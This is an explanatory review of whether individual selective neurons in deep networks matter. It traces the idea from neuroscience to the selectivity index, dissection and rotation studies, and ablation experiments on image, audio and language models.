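Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that pictures of single neurons encourage three assumptions: that the picture is representative of the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron is responsible for a clearly separate part of the task, and that the neuron's behaviour is representative of the network's. These assumptions match steps 2, 3 and 4 fairly closely.

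### The precedent in neuroscience

By the time deep networks became popular, neuroscientists had been studying brains one cell at a time for decades. Leavitt and Morcos call this the standard first approach to the nervous system and note that it led to several Nobel Prizes.

In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while projecting spots and slits of light. They first mapped each cell's receptive field, the area of the retina where light affects the cell's firing. One cell fired weakly when a small spot fell on the centre of its field, and not at all when a large spot covered the whole field. A narrow vertical slit made it fire strongly, while a horizontal slit had no effect.

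Hubel and Wiesel explained this by adding up excitation and inhibition. Light on the long central strip of the field excited the cell, and light on either side inhibited it. A simplified version uses a 3-by-3 grid with weights of 2 in the middle column and −1 in the two outer columns. Light on the central square alone gives a sum of 2. A vertical bar down the middle gives 6. A horizontal bar across the middle gives −1 + 2 − 1 = 0, and light on the whole grid gives 6 − 6 = 0.

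A filter in a convolutional network does the same calculation, which is how first-layer edge detectors come to respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle. So the comparison with neuroscience had a real basis, at least for early layers. Hubel and Wiesel also hoped that comparing responses at successive stages would show what each stage contributes to vision, which is close to step 4.

Horace Barlow made a bolder claim in a 1972 paper proposing a "neuron doctrine" for the psychology of perception. According to *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World*, Barlow held that a small number of active neurons in a very large, mostly silent population cause each perception. Each neuron responds to a key pattern, its "trigger feature", and keeps responding to it when other conditions change. Barlow's claim includes step 3 because it treats the active neurons as the cause of the perception.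 But "a small number" can mean several neurons acting together.

The most famous later examples are the "Jennifer Aniston cells", which are recorded cases of the "grandmother neurons" that helped motivate the search for a face neuron. A cell that responds selectively to one person makes it easier to believe that a network could contain a cat neuron.

Researchers took the measure, as well as the idea, from neuroscience. Morcos and colleagues cite three studies as inspiration for their selectivity index. De Valois, Yund and Hepler (1982) studied how cells in the visual cortex of macaques respond to a stimulus's angle and direction of movement. Britten and colleagues (1992) compared how well neurons and whole animals judge visual motion. Freedman and Assad (2006) studied how cells in the parietal cortex represent learned visual categories, which makes their study the closest of the three to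 class selectivity.

### Cells with mixed selectivity

Neuroscientists have been moving away from explanations based on single cells. Morcos and colleagues cite several studies of cells with mixed selectivity, which respond to combinations of things. Many of these cells look unselective individually, but researchers could accurately work out what an animal's task involved from the activity of a whole population. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that neuroscientists have found or proposed such population codes in many brain regions, especially the motor cortex.

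Suppose, for example, that the brightness of a picture varies between 0 and 10, with an average of 5 for every class. Neuron A outputs the brightness, plus 1 if the picture shows a cat. Neuron B outputs only the brightness. A's average is 6 for cats and 5 for everything else, so its selectivity index is 1/11, or 0.09. B's index is 0. Each neuron has little or no selectivity for cats, but together they identify cats perfectly, because A's output minus B's is 1 for every cat picture and 0 for every other picture.

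Morcos studied population activity in the cortex, in a 2016 paper with Harvey, before he studied class selectivity in artificial networks. Some of the researchers who brought the class selectivity index into machine learning therefore also helped bring in the doubts about single cells.

Neuroscientists also had a practical reason to study brain cells one at a time, since recording from a single cell could take hours. Hubel and Wiesel recorded several hundred cells but based their findings on 45 that they had observed for two to nine hours each. They said they might have missed many silent cells. This reason for concentrating on single neurons does not apply to artificial networks, where researchers can record every neuron's response to every picture.

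### Findings that people can put into words

A description like "this neuron detects lamps" is easier to understand and remember than a list of 512 activations. Leavitt and Morcos call selectivity "extremely alluring" for this reason, and note that researchers often use it to explain what a network is doing.

Looking at one neuron at a time avoids having to think about spaces with many dimensions, where intuition works badly. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* illustrates the problem with the normal distribution, or bell curve. In one dimension, about 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the centre. But suppose a layer has 512 neurons, and each activation independently follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance from the centre is the sum of 512 squared activations, each 1 on average, so the distance is about √512, or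 22.6. Nearly every point lies between 20 and 25 from the centre, so the points form a thin shell with practically none near the middle.

A method that generates a neuron's preferred input can still produce a misleading image. Leavitt and Morcos repeat an example from Huszár, in which a neuron responds most strongly to pictures of random static. The single most probable picture of static is uniform grey, because grey is the most probable value for each pixel, but actual static almost never looks like that. The method may therefore produce a grey square instead of static.

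In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) measured how often people agreed on a word for a neuron in a generative adversarial network (GAN) that produces pictures of living rooms. They collected 3,728 descriptions of the 512 neurons in one layer of the generator, the part of the GAN that makes the pictures. Each description was based on the pictures that activated the neuron most. For 201 neurons (39%), at least half of the descriptions used the same word, such as "sofa" or "fireplace".

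People can agree on a word for a neuron and still be wrong. People who saw the 20 pictures that most activated one neuron called it a "sofa" neuron, but in a sample of 1,000 pictures, many of its activations were on ceilings, and the automatic method labelled it "ceiling". Short descriptions are attractive because they leave things out, and "sofa" left out much of what this neuron responded to.

### Selectivity without training for it

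The face neuron, the sentiment neuron and the object detectors in scene networks were interesting because researchers had not trained the networks to form them. In their work on Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues called a representation disentangled if its separate neurons match separate meaningful factors. They suggested that one way to understand a partly disentangled network is to find those neurons and read out what they contain.

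In the GAN experiments, for example, the generator learned from photographs of dining rooms, without labels for the objects in them. One of its neurons nevertheless matched dining tables with an IoU of 0.34, which is high for this method. The tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewing angle, and Bau and colleagues could see nothing they had in common except being tables. In all, 31 of the layer's 512 neurons matched tables or parts of tables.

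Zhou and colleagues trained the same AlexNet design several times from different random starting weights and found similar numbers of concept detectors each time, so the detectors seem unlikely to be due to chance.

This is evidence that ordinary training tends to produce selective neurons, but not that the network needs them, because a by-product of training can appear as regularly as a part the network uses. Leavitt and Morcos similarly argue that finding selective neurons is a weak test of their importance unless one knows how many to expect by chance and whether they could exist even if selectivity were unimportant.

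### A cheap measure that fits into training

The selectivity index takes little computing. The CIFAR-10 network of Morcos and colleagues has 2,816 feature maps across its 11 convolutional layers. Running the 10,000 test pictures through the network once is enough to calculate an index for every feature map. Hubel and Wiesel, by contrast, spent between 90 and 405 hours on their 45 cells.

Testing whether neurons matter takes more computation than measuring their selectivity. Ablating each of the 2,816 feature maps in turn takes 2,816 runs through the test set, and ablating every possible pair takes almost 4 million. This may help explain why researchers studied selectivity so much more often than importance.

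Network Dissection is similarly convenient, since it can score every neuron in a convolutional network without further training.

Leavitt and Morcos chose the index partly because it is similar to other widely used measures and easy to compute, but mainly because it is differentiable. This means that one can calculate how much it would change if a neuron's activations changed slightly:

change in SI per unit of μmax = 2μ−max / (μmax + μ−max)²

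change in SI per unit of μ−max = −2μmax / (μmax + μ−max)²

For the "mostly cat" neuron, with a μmax of 2.0 and a μ−max of 0.33, these come to about 0.12 and −0.73. Lowering its average response to other classes raises the index six times as fast as increasing its response to cats by the same amount. Training uses such rates of change to adjust weights, so Leavitt and Morcos could add the index to the training objective and push selectivity up or down. A measure such as precision can't be added directly, because a count of the top 60 pictures stays the same under most small changes and then jumps.

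These advantages make step 1 easy to carry out for a whole network, but the later steps need separate evidence. Because the index is differentiable, researchers could eventually use it to gather some of that evidence by testing whether networks need selective neurons at all.

### Are neurons the natural parts of a network?

One reason to treat neurons as a network's natural parts is that the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons have weighted sums of 3 and −1. The ReLU turns these into 3 and 0. One could also describe the original pair by its total, 2, and its difference, 4. A ReLU would leave both of those numbers unchanged, so converting back would give 3 and −1 instead of 3 and 0. The result depends on which numbers the ReLU acts on, and in a network those are the individual neurons' weighted sums.

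The next layer first computes weighted sums of the activations, so it can use the sum or difference of two neurons as easily as either neuron alone. It is therefore unclear whether a single neuron is more meaningful than any other weighted combination of neurons, called a direction.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared the two directly. They searched pictures that the network had not seen in training for the ones with the highest value of

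⟨φ(x), v⟩

Here φ(x) is the list of activations in a layer for picture x, and v is a list of weights, one per neuron. The brackets mean multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The researchers studied a single neuron by giving it a weight of 1 and all the others 0, and a random direction by choosing the weights at random.

In a network trained on handwritten digits, the pictures that most activated one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom, and the pictures with the highest values along one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet gave similar results with photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single neurons were no better than random directions at picking out pictures with a shared feature, and that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations. Szegedy's coauthor Fergus studied individual feature maps with Zeiler in the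 same year, and another coauthor, Sutskever, later helped discover the sentiment neuron.

Their evidence was informal. They published rows of top pictures and judged by eye that each row had something in common, but they did not report how many neurons or random directions passed this test.

Bau and colleagues repeated the comparison quantitatively. They took the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes and applied a random rotation to their activations. A rotation replaces the 256 activations with 256 weighted combinations of them, while keeping all distances and angles between points the same. The rotated layer matched 80% fewer concepts than the original. If meaningful directions were everywhere, the two should have matched about the same number. When they rotated the layer only part of the way, the number of matched concepts fell gradually as the rotation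 increased.

The rotation removed no information, because a network that first reverses it and then continues as before gives exactly the same outputs. To check whether a network could also learn from the rotated activations, Zhou and colleagues kept the convolutional layers fixed and retrained the layers above them from scratch. Accuracy was 51.9% after retraining with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones, compared with 50.3% for the original network. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number of concepts fell in both.

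The two studies disagree at least partly because they used different tests. Zhou and colleagues show a combination of neurons whose top pictures look like a consistent set of heads, but its IoU, measured over the whole dataset, is lower than that of the best single head neuron. So a random direction can look meaningful in its top few pictures and do worse on the rest. The rotation experiment is stronger evidence because it counts all the pictures, but it covers only labeled concepts and one layer of one network design.

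It also compares neurons only with random directions, which are a weak baseline. A direction chosen to match a concept might do better than any single neuron, and Bau and colleagues expected some concepts to be spread over several neurons. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* says many researchers came to prefer directions partly because neurons often respond to several unrelated things, while researchers can often find a combination of neurons that matches just one.

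The result also complicates step 3, because the rotated layer supported the same accuracy with only a fifth as many matched concepts. A layer can therefore work without neurons that people can name. Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalization has a similar effect, because it may let a network rotate its activations easily during training.

### Neurons as controls

A more practical attraction is that researchers can change a neuron's activation and see what happens, as Radford and colleagues did when they steered the tone of generated reviews. *GAN Dissection* took this furthest. Bau and colleagues first looked for neurons whose activity matched objects in the generated pictures, then forced neurons off or on to find out which ones caused the objects to appear. They measured the average causal effect of a set of neurons on an object:

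effect = (average amount of the object with the neurons forced on) − (average amount with them forced off)

A separate network labelled the pixels of each picture to measure how much of an object the picture contained. Since objects tended to depend on several neurons, the researchers looked for sets of 20. A layer of 512 neurons has more than 10³⁵ such sets, too many to try. So they gave every neuron a setting between 0 and 1 for how strongly to intervene on it, and adjusted all the settings together to increase the effect, with a penalty that kept them small. The neurons with the highest settings were the most promising candidates for the set.

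In pictures of conference rooms, switching off 20 neurons removed most of the people, and switching off other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were also much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is harder to remove when nearly every training picture of that kind of room includes it, as with chairs in conference rooms and windows in bedrooms.

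The effect of forcing neurons on also depended on the surroundings. Activating 20 "door" neurons at one spot on a church building added a door that matched the building in size, material and style. Activating the same neurons in the sky or on trees had no such effect, presumably because later layers suppressed the signal.

The most useful application was repairing pictures. In about ten minutes, a person could look through the pictures that most strongly activated each neuron in a layer and pick out 20 neurons associated with visible flaws. The researchers then switched off these neurons and compared the resulting pictures with real photographs using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much two collections of pictures differ.

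| Neurons switched off | Distance from real photographs (lower is better) | Judged more realistic than the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | |
| 20 chosen for visible flaws | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 chosen at random | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The random set shows that switching off 20 arbitrary neurons has no benefit. The researchers calculated the distances on pictures that strongly activated the flawed neurons, so the improvement for an average picture is probably smaller.

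These experiments test the causal claim in step 3 directly, which selectivity scores can't do. However, Bau and colleagues controlled a set of 20 neurons chosen for their effect on the picture, not for a high selectivity index. A generator is also a favourable case because the effect is visible in the output, and these experiments don't show whether a classifier depends on its selective neurons.

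### How widely the approach spread

Leavitt and Morcos survey this literature in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* and describe some form of single-neuron selectivity as the basis of many approaches to understanding deep networks. They single out the sentiment neuron and the GoogLeNet pictures as examples that influenced many later studies, and cite 13 works in support.

The list is better evidence of the approach's popularity than of the two studies' influence, because it includes those two studies and at least two earlier ones: the work on object detectors in scene networks (2014) and Karpathy's study of LSTM cells (2015). It does show that researchers had used the approach on image classifiers, language models and translation models, with methods ranging from coloured text to numerical indices.

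Tests of what selective neurons do came later. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues listed studies that highlighted selective neurons, going back to the face and cat neurons of 2011. They wrote that none of these studies had tested how a neuron's selectivity relates to its importance to the network, so the listed work had not systematically checked step 3.

### Intuition in place of tests

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos argue that this was part of a wider problem, in which interpretability researchers relied too much on results that felt convincing and too little on falsifiable hypotheses, which an experiment could show to be wrong. A striking picture can produce a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate. They advise researchers to "question their 'wow'", meaning to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels.

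Their other main example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced all of a network's trained weights with random ones and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. Those maps could not have been explaining what the network had learned. They looked plausible largely because they emphasised edges, which people also find important.

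Leavitt and Morcos show how to strengthen a claim by revising one in stages. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function is too vague to test. "If selectivity is important, we should find selective neurons" is testable but weak, for the reasons given above. A better version predicts that ablating selective neurons will lower accuracy. Their strongest version predicts that ablating neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on pictures of round objects, and that ablating more selective neurons will lower it further. It also includes a rival prediction that, if the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a direction that represents curves should do more damage than removing single neurons.

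They praise *GAN Dissection* for making causal claims of this kind. They want researchers to keep using intuition, which they consider essential for finding hypotheses.

The warning is consistent with the gap that Morcos and colleagues had found, but it comes from a position paper that did not count how many studies had tested their claims. Some of the best-known studies had tested theirs seriously. Radford and colleagues measured their neuron's accuracy on every test review, and Bau and colleagues designed the rotation experiment to find out whether labelling single neurons was meaningful. The criticism applies better to using such findings to explain the network.

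*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) takes up the same demand. It finds that causal methods, whose hypotheses are usually weakly to moderately falsifiable, come closer to meeting it but still fall short. A claim precise enough to help fix a network would need a stable part to intervene on, predictable effects, and clear criteria for success. The GAN experiments partly met these requirements. Each set of 20 neurons stayed the same from picture to picture, and the share of an object's pixels that disappeared was a clear criterion. The effects were harder to predict, and Bau and colleagues could only hypothesize about why the windows vanished from conference rooms but stayed in bedrooms.

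## Whether removing selective neurons harms a network

If a network uses its cat neuron to recognise cats, switching that neuron off should make the network worse at recognising cats. Switching neurons off, called ablation, is therefore the most direct check of step 3, the claim that a network uses what its selective neurons represent. Neuroscientists have long reasoned the same way. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites experiments that destroyed particular neurons in the visual cortex of cats to learn what those neurons contributed.

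### Switching a neuron off

Researchers usually ablate a neuron by setting its activation to zero for every test image, without retraining the network. In a convolutional network, they zero the whole feature map.

Studies that remove neurons measure the network's performance by accuracy or by loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the right class. Suppose removing a neuron lowers the probability of "cat" for a cat picture from 0.9 to 0.8. The network still predicts "cat", so its accuracy stays the same, but the loss for that picture rises from 0.11 to 0.22.

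Morcos and colleagues also tried fixing neurons at their average activation instead of zero. This did more damage in their CIFAR-10 networks, and they used zero for their other experiments. A very selective neuron, such as one that responds mainly to cats, already outputs zero for most pictures, so setting it to zero doesn't change the network's response to them. Setting it to its average would add a weak "cat" signal to those pictures.

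### Selectivity and overall damage

Morcos and colleagues compared neurons' selectivity with their importance in three networks: a fully connected network trained on MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They calculated each neuron's selectivity index and measured how much the loss on test images changed when they ablated it. They summarised the relationship with a rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones.

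On MNIST, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was 0.095, and removing many highly selective neurons made almost no difference. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so removing a selective feature map tended to do less damage than removing an unselective one. Most of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. On ImageNet, too, selective feature maps were no more important than others. The researchers worked at DeepMind, which told general readers that "cat neurons" were no more important than confusing ones (DeepMind, 2018).

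The flaws Gale and colleagues found in the selectivity index can't fully explain this result, because Morcos and colleagues repeated the experiments with mutual information and found it was also a poor guide to a neuron's importance. The results with mutual information were a little less consistent.

Morcos and colleagues also suggested that highly selective neurons might be harmful. They trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and found that these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels as neurons were removed. They also trained 200 networks of one design on the correct CIFAR-10 labels. The five that did best on new pictures withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Batch normalization, which lowers neurons' selectivity but raises their mutual information with class, also made networks more robust to ablation.

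This is indirect evidence that selectivity is harmful, because batch normalization changes much else about training and its benefits may not come from lower selectivity. The ablation results support the narrower conclusion that a neuron's selectivity is a poor predictor of how much the network as a whole would lose without it.

### Damage to particular classes

Zhou and colleagues replied a few months later that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. They ablated neurons in AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on ImageNet or on the 365 scene categories of Places, and recorded the change in accuracy for each class.

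One neuron in the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom". Removing a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. In an ImageNet network, removing a neuron that responded to commercial signs on white backgrounds mainly reduced accuracy on ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles.

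Removing a single neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points for over half of the neurons in that layer of the scene network. But overall accuracy fell by less than 1 point for every neuron in the three layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted. Each removal also slightly improved accuracy on a few classes, which had no apparent connection to what the neuron responded to.

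When a test set has equally many pictures of each class, the change in overall accuracy is the average of the changes for the individual classes. Places has 200 test pictures per class, or 73,000 in all. A 23-point fall for youth hostels is 46 pictures and a 15-point fall for bedrooms is 30. Together these 76 mistakes lower overall accuracy by

76 / 73,000 = 0.10 percentage points

The full drop of 0.2 points corresponds to about 146 pictures, so the other 363 classes together lost about 70, or roughly one for every five classes.

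Averaging the drop in accuracy over all classes also makes unselective neurons look more important. Suppose removing one neuron lowers accuracy on two of 365 classes by 20 points each, and removing another lowers it on all 365 by 1 point each. The average drop is 0.11 points for the first neuron and 1 point for the second, so the second looks about nine times as important. But if youth hostels are one of the two classes, someone who wants to know how the network recognises them would care far more about the first neuron.

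A neuron with a selectivity index of 1 is already silent outside its preferred class, so setting it to zero cannot change any prediction for pictures from other classes. At most, the network loses all its correct answers in one class, which lowers overall accuracy by 0.27 points with 365 classes and 0.1 points with ImageNet's 1,000. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10 the limit is 10 points, so averaging is a weaker explanation for the results there.

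Zhou and colleagues saw both effects in the same network. Removing a more selective neuron tended to reduce overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had reported, but it tended to reduce the accuracy of the worst-affected class more.

The largest of 365 changes in class accuracy will look big partly by chance, so Zhou and colleagues compared removing a neuron with removing a random direction. To remove a direction, they rotated the layer's activations at random, set one of the resulting combinations to zero, and rotated back. This did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing a neuron did, in both AlexNet and ResNet18.

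They also tested whether selectivity can predict which class is harmed most by removing a neuron. They trained a simple classifier on three scene networks, using each neuron's selectivity for all 365 classes, and tested it on two networks that started from different random weights. It picked the right class for 38% of the neurons, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing, so selectivity gives some information about which class will be harmed. However, as Leavitt and Morcos note, the class harmed most is not always the one the neuron prefers.

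### When another neuron carries the same information

Removing neurons one at a time can also underestimate their importance. Suppose neurons A and B both output 1 for cats and 0 for everything else, and the network answers "cat" if the sum of their outputs is above 0.5. For a cat, the sum is 2. Removing either neuron lowers it to 1, so the network still recognises every cat and neither neuron looks important. Removing both lowers it to 0, and the network misses every cat.

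Meyes and colleagues looked for pairs of neurons whose joint removal did more damage than the two separate removals added together. They used a very small network, with hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons, that classified 94.6% of MNIST digits correctly, and they found some of these pairs in the first hidden layer. After they removed one such pair, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes that it had still recognised when either neuron was removed alone.

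Single neurons in that network also differed greatly in how much they contributed to accuracy. Removing one lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points, and accuracy on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 by more than 80 points each. Removing another lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, mostly because of errors on the digit 1, and removing a third lowered it by only 1.4. These drops are far larger than any Zhou and colleagues saw, because a layer with just 20 neurons has little room for redundancy.

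Dropout, a common training technique, switches off randomly chosen neurons. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network trained this way could protect itself by copying information from one neuron to several others. It would need only enough copies to withstand the share of neurons that dropout removes, and might still fail if more were removed.

Zhou and colleagues also found that dropout changed the effect of removing neurons. When they applied it to the last convolutional layer, removing any one neuron from that layer did much less damage to the worst-affected class. However, removing neurons from the previous layer did more damage, and overall accuracy was 2% lower. Batch normalization also reduced the class-specific damage, while accuracy stayed similar to the original network's. Training methods therefore partly determine how much a network depends on any one neuron.

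### Removing many neurons at once

Because of this redundancy, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, ranked neurons and removed them cumulatively from the top or the bottom of the ranking. They used fully connected networks trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and averaged each result over 35 or 50 networks.

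One of their rankings used mutual information. For another, they replaced the selectivity index with a measure based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions:

KL selectivity = max over classes y of D(P(T | y) ‖ P(T))

T records whether the neuron is active, P(T) is how often that happens over all pictures, and P(T | y) is how often it happens for pictures of class y. With ten equally common classes, a neuron that fires for every picture of one class and nothing else scores log₂(1 / 0.1), or 3.32 bits. A neuron that fires for every picture in five classes and nothing else scores log₂(1 / 0.5), or 1 bit. This measure ranks the single-class neuron higher, as the selectivity index does, while mutual information does not.

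Amjad and colleagues found considerable redundancy in the CIFAR-10 networks. In the 500-neuron fourth hidden layer, they had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranked neurons before the network could no longer classify anything, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy. In the third layer, about 70 neurons were active. Removing them disabled the network, while removing all the others made almost no difference.

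When all the neurons of an MNIST network were ranked together, removing the ones with the lowest mutual information did more damage than removing neurons at random. These neurons were mostly in the first layer, where they detected general features that the next layer needed, so the result doesn't confirm that informative neurons matter less. Within a single layer, removing the neurons with the highest mutual information or KL selectivity usually hurt most, at least in networks with ReLUs.

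Amjad and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each group reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose three first-layer neurons have selectivity scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and removing each one lowers accuracy by 4, 5 and 6 points respectively. Three second-layer neurons have scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and removing each one lowers accuracy by 1, 2 and 3 points. The rank correlation between selectivity and accuracy loss is 1 within each layer but −0.54 across all six neurons.

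They argue that this resolves the conflict with Morcos and colleagues. It probably explains part of the conflict, since selectivity rises with depth and early layers are more sensitive to ablation. But Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation layer by layer, and found a negative relationship in the early layers of their CIFAR-10 network and none in the later ones. Mixing layers can't produce a negative relationship within a single layer. Batch normalization may matter, because Morcos and colleagues normally used it in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks that had it. The relationship was also weak in networks that used the smoother sigmoid nonlinearity instead of the ReLU.

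### Results from later layers

Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, also analyzed layers separately. They removed neurons one at a time from two fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG-19, fc6 and fc7, which have 4,096 neurons each. The table compares their rank correlations with those of Morcos and colleagues. A negative correlation means that removing more selective neurons did less damage.

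| Study | Network | Neurons compared | Correlation between selectivity and damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | MNIST network | All layers | 0.095 |
| Morcos and colleagues | CIFAR-10 network | All layers | −0.428 |
| Kanda and colleagues | AlexNet | fc6 | −0.43 |
| Kanda and colleagues | AlexNet | fc7 | −0.09 |
| Kanda and colleagues | VGG-19 | fc6 | −0.32 |
| Kanda and colleagues | VGG-19 | fc7 | −0.10 |

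Removing some selective neurons from fc6 even improved the network's performance. Kanda and colleagues examined 597 such neurons in AlexNet and measured how removing them affected each class. Removing one typically made the network slightly worse on the neuron's preferred class and slightly better on the others, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' findings.

Kanda and colleagues then removed many neurons at once and varied the mix of selective and less selective neurons that remained. Networks with both kinds did better than networks with only one. "Less selective" is relative here, since the median index in AlexNet's fc6 was 0.90, and one of the neurons used to illustrate non-selectivity scored 0.71, as high as the invented "mostly cat" neuron. Random variation probably raised the scores, because the study used only the five best-recognised pictures of each class.

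Ranadive and colleagues found that the effect of removing selective feature maps from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet depended on their depth in the network. They divided the network into four modules, each a group of consecutive layers, and removed feature maps from one module at a time. In the first three modules, removing the most selective maps first did less damage than removing maps in random order. In the last module, removing the most selective maps first did more damage than random removal, which they expected because those layers supply class information directly to the output.

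The result for the last module is notable because Ranadive and colleagues measured overall accuracy, which understates the harm of removing a single selective neuron. Removing many of them can affect many classes at once, so the damage shows up in the average. However, the studies still disagree about late layers, where Morcos and colleagues found no relationship and Kanda and colleagues found a negative one. Differences in network design, training and the number of neurons removed could all contribute, and no study has varied these one at a time.

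Class selectivity is also only one kind of selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos cite work by Ukita (2018), who found that removing neurons strongly selective for edges at a particular angle hurt accuracy more than removing weakly selective ones. Amjad and colleagues add that this was true of early layers, while removing such neurons from deeper layers had little effect. An early edge detector can be important to the network because images of so many classes contain edges.

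### The 20 neurons behind a ski resort

In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues first found the neurons that mattered most to a class and then looked at what those neurons responded to, rather than starting with selective neurons and asking whether they mattered.

"Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network" used a VGG-16 network trained on 365 kinds of scene, and removed each of the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer in turn. After each removal, it measured how well the network could tell each class from all the others, on a balanced test where guessing scores 50%. The four neurons whose removal most reduced accuracy on "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

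| Neurons removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 neurons left the network barely able to tell ski resorts from other scenes, although its overall accuracy hardly changed. With only those 20 left, it still recognised ski resorts well but could do almost nothing else. The same happened for the other classes. Removing the 20 most important neurons for a class lowered its score to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6%.

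Bau and colleagues ranked the neurons on training pictures and measured the damage on separate ones, so luck in the selection can't explain such large effects. Zhou and colleagues had found a similar pattern in AlexNet, where removing the ten neurons that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40 points on average, while removing random neurons had almost no effect.

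However, in both experiments the researchers chose neurons by how much damage removing them caused, not by their selectivity. The results show that a small group of neurons supports each class, but don't show that a high selectivity index would identify that group. Bau and colleagues found that the neurons that best matched a nameable concept tended to be important for many classes, while neurons important for just one class, or for none, were harder to interpret. A neuron that responds to snow, for example, is easy to name but need not be selective for any single class.

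### Selective neurons against random ones

Later studies have tried to close this gap by removing neurons chosen for what they respond to and comparing the damage with that from removing random neurons. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* did this in 2026 with an audio transformer trained on unlabelled sound, which has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. For each class of sound, the researchers recorded the share of clips that activated each neuron. They then selected neurons that were active for few classes but often active for one of them.

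In a test on emotional speech, 22 selective neurons responded to both anger and happiness. Switching them off lowered the model's accuracy on those two emotions and only slightly changed its accuracy on the others. Switching off 22 random neurons had smaller effects, scattered across the classes. We would expect these results if selective neurons help the model recognise the emotions they respond to.

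In a test on music, classical and jazz shared 26 selective neurons. The original model recognised both genres perfectly. Removing the shared neurons mainly improved accuracy on country and pop, while removing random neurons had no effect. The researchers think the model had relied too much on the shared neurons and so misclassified some country and pop. These neurons clearly influenced the output, but not in the simple way their selectivity suggested.

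The random groups matched the selective groups only in size. Since the selection favoured neurons that fire often, the selective neurons' higher activity may explain some of the difference. A stricter comparison would use equally active neurons with no preference for the class.

*Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a clearer match between neurons' selectivity and the effect of removing them. It tested three models on multiple-choice questions about pictures, covering 25 cultural groups. Removing the neurons that responded to one culture mainly reduced performance on questions about that culture, while removing random neurons changed little.

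*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) provides an especially clean test, using a transformer trained on a number puzzle. Some neurons in its last layer respond when only one digit can go in a particular cell. On 1,000 boards with two such cells, the researchers fixed the neuron or neurons for one cell at their average activation. The probability of the correct digit in that cell fell by 0.59, while the model's score for the other cell barely changed. The other cell was on the same board, so it served as a control for general damage. These neurons sit just before the output, where a close link between selectivity and importance is most likely.

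### Restoring neurons instead of removing them

Another way to test a neuron is to damage the input and then repair only that neuron. Singh and Krishna (2026) did this with a model of radar images in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*. Speckle is a grainy noise in these images, caused by interference between radar echoes. The model receives 49 of an image's 196 patches and fills in the rest, which it does less accurately when there is speckle.

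The researchers found 36 neurons that responded selectively to speckle, even with most of the image hidden. They ran the model on a clean version and a speckled version of the same artificial scene, then replaced the chosen neurons' speckled activations with their clean ones. They scored each reconstruction by its correlation with the true scene and calculated

recovery = (restored score − speckled score) / (clean score − speckled score)

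In one set of scenes, the clean score was 0.951 and the speckled score was 0.678. Restoring a group of 64 first-layer neurons, which were not the speckle-selective ones, raised the speckled score to 0.801, a recovery of 45% of the 0.273 difference. Restoring the 36 speckle-selective neurons made the reconstruction slightly worse, with a recovery of −2.5%.

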